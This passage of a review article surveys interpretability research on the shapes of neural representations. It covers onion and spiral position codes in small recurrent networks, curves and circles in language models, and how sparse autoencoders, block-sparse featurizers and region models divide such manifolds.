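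An onion is less useful to a transformer for this task. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) points out that transformers keep the whole sequence available, which makes copying easy. They also have no single running state from which to subtract each token after producing it. Rescaling activations, as transformers do, wouldn't by itself rule out an onion, because multiplying (1, 0.1) by any positive number leaves the first number ten times the second.

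Geiger and colleagues, in a text that cites work from 2026, write that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly.

State space models such as Mamba are a more likely place to find onions, since they compress their whole input into a fixed-size state, as GRUs do. Existing studies of these models mostly address other questions. *LaTIM* (2025) trained Mamba models to repeat strings of 50 tokens but analysed the interactions between tokens rather than magnitudes in the state. Oruganti (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders and found that 99.98% of Mamba's features had a match in the transformer Pythia. The method identifies directions, so it wasn't designed to detect a code in which magnitude represents position.

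*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) provides indirect evidence from larger recurrent models trained to copy. In these models, stored information can fade as new tokens arrive, which is one way to give each position its own scale. In models with one decay factor for each attention head, switching off the decay without retraining left accuracy unchanged, so they don't use fading to encode position. In models with a separate factor for each channel, accuracy fell. But many of those channels erased almost everything within one step, and an onion needs layers that shrink gradually. These results don't rule out a magnitude code, because a model could also vary how strongly it writes each token.

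### From onions to spirals

The closest follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to English words. It studies an LSTM with 128 dimensions that repeats words one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. Phonemes changed the network's state less towards the end of a word, as in an onion. In three untrained networks the changes stayed about the same size, so the shrinking is learned.

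The direction in which a phoneme pushed the state also changed with its position, which would not happen if magnitude alone encoded position. The directions were similar at neighbouring positions but close to perpendicular at distant ones. Momeni's team therefore proposed a spiral, in which a phoneme's vector both shrinks and rotates as its position advances.

To test this, they replaced one phoneme in the state and checked whether the network produced the intended word. When the edit turned a real word into an invented one, the spiral formula succeeded 72% of the time and the original onion formula 63%. Edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position never succeeded. The spiral's advantage came mostly from the fourth position onwards, where the magnitudes are small and harder to tell apart. Adding rotation to a scale that only decays raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it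 to the original onion formula lowered accuracy slightly. When both words were real, the onion and spiral formulas each succeeded more than 99% of the time, so the evidence for rotation comes entirely from the edits that produced invented words.

Momeni and colleagues found a similar decline in magnitude in recordings from human auditory cortex, where later phonemes in a word changed the activity less. The decline remained when they compared phonemes that were about equally predictable. This evidence is correlational, and the recordings had too few repetitions of each phoneme to test for rotation.

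Rotation is also useful when a network can't remove items in order. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which small recurrent networks must reproduce an input after a fixed delay. A linear recurrence applies the same matrix to the state at each step, so the direction of a feature's vector can encode how long ago it appeared. A ReLU readout can then select features of one age and remove negative interference from the others, as in the toy models of superposition.

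A spiral code is intermediate between the two codes in the GRUs. Without rotation, it is an onion code. If each step rotated a phoneme's vector into new, perpendicular dimensions, every position would have its own subspace. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle between positions grows towards 90° in larger networks, but so far they have studied only one network of one size.

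## What the cases show about features as directions

The cases differ in what a point in the shape means and in how thoroughly researchers have tested it. In the table, "predicted" means researchers calculated the shape before looking for it in the network, and "found" means they noticed it in the network first.

| Shape | What position in it means | Network | Predicted or found | Baseline | Intervention |
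|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes of feature directions | Each corner is a feature | Toy models | Found, then explained | A linear model gains nothing from overlap | None |
| Regular simplex of class averages | Each corner is an image class | Image classifiers | Found, then derived | Angles were less uniform earlier in training | None |
| Polytopes of word categories | Each corner is a category | Output layers of language models | Predicted | Random word lists also form simplices | Language directions gave limited control |
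| Belief triangle | Probability of each hidden state | Small transformers | Predicted | Shuffled beliefs fail, but some untrained networks do well | Works in one plane, but not in the one first published |
| Belief disk | Prediction for a process with no finite set of hidden states | Transformers and recurrent networks | Predicted | Untrained networks fit poorly | None |
| Factored beliefs | Belief about each hidden part | Small transformers | Predicted | Joint beliefs need many more dimensions | Worked in several loops, failed in two |
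| Beliefs learned from a prompt | Probability of each hidden state | Six open language models | Predicted | Memory of recent letters explains part of the fit | Moved the next prediction in late layers |
| Candidate simplices | Possibly a mixture of kinds of text | Gemma-2-9B | Found | Three random clusters passed the same screening | Supports one edge |
| Curve of estimated means | Mean of a list of numbers | Llama-3.2-1B | Found | Straight paths made predictions too broad | The curved path did better |
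| Circles of days and months | Day or month | GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Found | Word embeddings also contain a circle of months | Changed the answers of the two larger models |
| Number helix | Number | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3.1 8B | Found | Numbers in random order had no useful effect | Changed the answers to sums |
| Rippled curve | Characters so far in the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Found | PCA turns any gradual path into waves | Changed the line breaks |
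| Onion | Place in a sequence, by magnitude | Small GRUs | Found | Similar networks without feedback use linear codes | 83–87% of edits worked |
| Spiral | Place in a word, by magnitude and angle | One LSTM | Found | Magnitudes don't shrink in untrained networks | 72% of the harder edits worked |

The polytopes formed by features, image classes and word categories are arrangements of directions. Beliefs occupy regions whose points are mixtures. The circles, the helix, and the curves for means and character counts are curved manifolds. The onion and the spiral encode information in magnitude.

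Most of the predicted shapes come from small networks trained on processes that the researchers wrote themselves. In pretrained models, researchers usually saw the shape first, often in a PCA plot, so the evidence for it depends more on interventions. Beliefs learned from a prompt are the only case where researchers both calculated the shape in advance and intervened successfully inside a pretrained model's layers. That intervention may have changed only the part of the belief that determines the next token.

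### Addition and scaling

Olah calls features linear if they combine by addition and if scaling a feature changes only its intensity. These two conditions separate the cases better than counting dimensions. The polytopes in toy models meet both conditions, and a circle of weekdays can also meet both if it forms the rim of a cone. Beliefs about independent processes and the tokens in an onion code combine by addition but fail the scaling condition.

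Features therefore still combine by addition in almost every case. The clearest evidence against this comes from Llama-3.2-1B, where the curves for the mean and the standard deviation don't simply add up. Most cases in the table therefore require features with more dimensions, but no new account of how features combine. The cases do contradict the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. The onion code is the clearest counterexample, although it comes from very small networks.

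Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, argues that curves in several dimensions are compatible with both the linear representation hypothesis and superposition. He writes the vector for a value z, such as a year, as

φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + … + f_d(z)u_d

Each f is a function of the value z, and each u is a direction. The shape of the curve determines which properties of z a linear readout can recover. On a flat circle of months, for example, every linear readout has the same average over January and July as over April and October, so none can be high in both January and July and low in both April and October. Such a readout becomes possible if the curve also has a wave in additional dimensions that completes two cycles a year.

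Modell's probe searches for the functions and their readouts together. He applied it to Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half for testing. The model represented several functions of the release date linearly, some more precisely than the date itself, and combinations of these functions roughly separated the decades. By steering along the fitted curve, he could influence the model to complete prompts about release dates with the years he targeted.

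In this account, a curve is a collection of ordinary linear readouts, but they aren't independent features because a single date determines all their values.

### Curves made of single directions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains curves without multidimensional features. It assumes the linear representation hypothesis, and also that a feature's strength is never negative and that at most K features are active in any text.

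They prove that this description is unique if every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. No other well-behaved dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer features per text, and a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features for some texts. For example, they imagine a vocabulary with one word for "tree by a sidewalk" and none for "tree". The combined word saves an entry, but describing a tree on its own takes a second word meaning "no sidewalk".

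By another of their theorems, an SAE too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones, given a suitable limit on active features. Larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

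To account for curves, they gave the Gemini model all 366 dates of the year and recorded how strongly each date activated twelve month-related features from the largest SAE. PCA on these activation strengths recovered a curve of dates without using the features' directions. The same method recovered a curve of 374 colours from eight colour features. Correlated activations are therefore enough to produce a curve. For instance, if dates near the end of January activate features for both January and February, the points move gradually from one month to the next.

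This result shows that curves are compatible with single directions, but it is weak evidence that the directions are the real units. Peng and colleagues chose the features by exploratory inspection, and, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs its input well must preserve the input's shape in some form.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover every curve either. Its condition fails for a quantity like Haiku's character count, because features for 10 and 90 characters would never be active together. The current line can't have both counts at once, whereas a text can mention both January and July. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts and name residual streams as a natural next step.

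### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Researchers at Goodfire take manifolds as the natural units. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* says that straight lines "are not the universal 'atoms' of neural cognition", though it still considers SAE features useful. The post accompanies the work of Bhalla and colleagues, who distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

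- In compact capture, a small, fixed group of features reconstructs every point, and their strengths act as coordinates.
- In shattering, different features cover different parts of the manifold, with almost no overlap.
- In dilution, many features overlap and partly duplicate each other, and no small group reconstructs the whole.

Suppose the seven days of the week form a circle at the rim of a cone. Three features whose directions surround the cone can capture the circle compactly, because all three are active every day, in proportions that vary by day. Seven features that are each active on one day would shatter the circle into separate days. A mixture of features for single days, weekends and overlapping parts of the week would dilute it.

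Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic data with known manifolds. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and made each input by adding together points from a few of them. SAEs with 512 features captured the manifolds best when they used about four features per input. SAEs with fewer active features shattered the manifolds, and SAEs with more diluted them.

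They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each known manifold, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance levelled off only after the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. In the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had some features that were active every ten years, which track the final digit, and others that track the decade.

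Individual features differed a great deal between these SAEs, but Bhalla and colleagues found that the SAEs' codes for the points on one manifold agreed closely. They conclude that the manifold is the stable object and the features are interchangeable ways of dividing it.

This seems to conflict with the persistent features that Peng and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. Bhalla's team compared different SAE designs on a residual stream, while Peng's team compared different sizes of one design on text embeddings and allowed more active features in larger SAEs. Under Peng's theory, much of the instability would come from SAEs that are too small or too sparse. The 70% figure also covers features of every kind, so it doesn't show whether the features along a curve persist.

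When an SAE has divided a manifold among several features, those features have to be grouped to recover it. Bhalla and colleagues did this by fitting a model that gives each pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after accounting for how common each feature is and for its links to other features. Grouping features with strong couplings of either sign recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a previously unknown one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

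Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity between directions to find their circles, but this measure failed to group the features correctly in a small test with three known manifolds. The couplings also become unreliable when features respond to several things, and Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround.

### Why directions lie where they do

Superposition explains why directions overlap and why a network should keep their interference small, but not which features should lie near each other. Jake Mendel made this argument in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). For instance, a list of nearly perpendicular features leaves out the circular order of the weekdays.

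Li, Michaud and colleagues found more such structure among SAE directions in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024). Some directions formed parallelograms like the one for man, woman, king and queen, and these became clearer after the researchers removed distracting directions such as word length. On a larger scale, features for mathematics and code lay together in a "lobe". Features that were often active together also lay closer together than expected by chance.

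Word co-occurrence is one possible explanation for the structure, as it is for the circle of months. Another is that the SAE creates some of it. Peng and colleagues suggest that a small SAE merges features that often occur together. Its directions for words beginning with "ab" and "ap" would then both contain the direction for words beginning with "a", which would make them similar. For 23 such prefixes, they found that the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features to 0.008 in one with 131,072.

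If lobes result from such merging, they should also fade in larger SAEs. Merging can't explain the circle of weekdays, because PCA finds that circle in activations without any SAE.

### Dictionaries of blocks and regions

If manifolds are the units, researchers can search for subspaces directly. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do this in *Structuring Sparsity* with block-sparse featurizers, which group a dictionary's directions into blocks of b. For each input, the standard version keeps only the k blocks with the largest coefficients overall. The coefficients in those blocks can take any value, positive or negative. The length of a block's coefficient vector gives the strength of the concept, and its direction gives the variant, such as which part of an arch an image patch shows.

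Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions instead. Their model is a mixture of factor analysers, which treats activations as draws from thousands of Gaussian clouds. Each cloud has a centre μ and ten directions of local variation, the columns of a matrix W, so an activation is approximately μ + Wz, where z holds its coordinates along those directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region covered film genres and another covered uses of the word "National". Larger themes such as emotion spanned several neighbouring regions.

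Fel and colleagues compared these methods on sums of known manifolds and measured how much of each manifold's variance a single unit could recover:

| Method | Basic unit | An activation is | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | A direction | A sum of a few directions | 53% |
| Block-sparse featurizers | A subspace | A sum of points from a few subspaces | 93–97% |
| Local-region model | A centre with local directions | A point in one region, or an average over several | 38% |

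The region model does badly because averages can't reproduce sums. If one manifold contributes (1, 0) and another (0, 1), the activation is (1, 1), but every weighted average of the two lies on the segment between them. Adding the regions' contributions instead raised the figure to 88%. The test favours block-sparse featurizers, since the data follow exactly the model they assume. It shows they can recover such manifolds, but not that real activations are built this way.

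On real activations, the comparison is less one-sided. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that a region model explained only about 55% of the variance, compared with about 85% for most SAEs. Yet Shafran and colleagues found that region models were better than SAEs at isolating the information behind a model's answers. On a benchmark about continents, countries, languages and multiple-choice questions, region models scored 4 to 15 points higher in all eight comparisons. But Shafran and colleagues trained the region models on the benchmark's training examples, which may have given these models an advantage over general-purpose SAEs.

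Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, still did better in six of the eight comparisons. In Gemma-2-2B, using only the regions' centres barely changed the scores for continents, countries and languages but lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 80% to 39%. Some information therefore lies in the position within a region.

Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving activations partway towards a region's centre. The median score for following the intended concept while staying fluent was about twice that of steering with SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one Llama layer. Prompting the model worked better than either method.

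Fel and colleagues tested block-sparse featurizers on the image model DINOv3 by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits, largely because it takes fewer to identify the active features. Picking out 40 active directions among 4,000 takes about 319 bits, but if the same directions form 1,000 blocks of four, picking out ten active blocks takes only 78. Larger blocks also need more coefficients, however, and the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used about three.

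Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, conclude that most concepts in these vision models are multidimensional. The measurements don't fully establish this, because a block can also hold several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. For example, a general feature for pets and separate features for cats and dogs could share a block, and this would save bits just as a block for one multidimensional concept does. The researchers also expect that block sparsity won't suit every kind of model.

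Among InceptionV1's curve detectors, individual neurons and SAE features each respond to a narrow range of orientations, but a single block covered the full range. As a curve turned through 360°, waves with one, two and three cycles accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variation. The wave with two cycles explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°. A linear readout of a flat circle can't produce that response. The waves needn't be a special code for orientation, because the months have a similar pattern of declining shares whenever their similarity falls with distance.

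### Evidence that would separate the readings

Gurnee and colleagues hold that Haiku's character count can be described equivalently as a curve or as ten overlapping features. This is right for reconstructing activations, but the two descriptions lead to different expectations about other experiments.

If single directions are the units, SAEs should divide a curve into a set of features that stops changing as the SAEs grow, and SAEs trained on other data should find the same set. If the curve is the unit, larger SAEs should keep cutting it into smaller pieces, with boundaries that shift from one training run to the next. Researchers could test this on the line-break task in open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

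The activations between known values also matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weekdays form separate clusters, which favours describing them as seven distinct features. But Haiku's attention heads compare character counts with line widths in the same way all along the curve. This is hard to describe one feature at a time, so it favours describing the counts as a curve. The better description may therefore differ between concepts, even within one model.

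Neither an SAE nor a block-sparse featurizer would reveal a magnitude code. If a language model stored a token at scale 1 when it came first in a list and at scale 0.1 when it came second, both methods would show one feature at two strengths, and a researcher would probably read the difference as intensity. To detect the code, the researcher would have to rescale the feature inside the running model and check whether the output changes in kind or only in degree.
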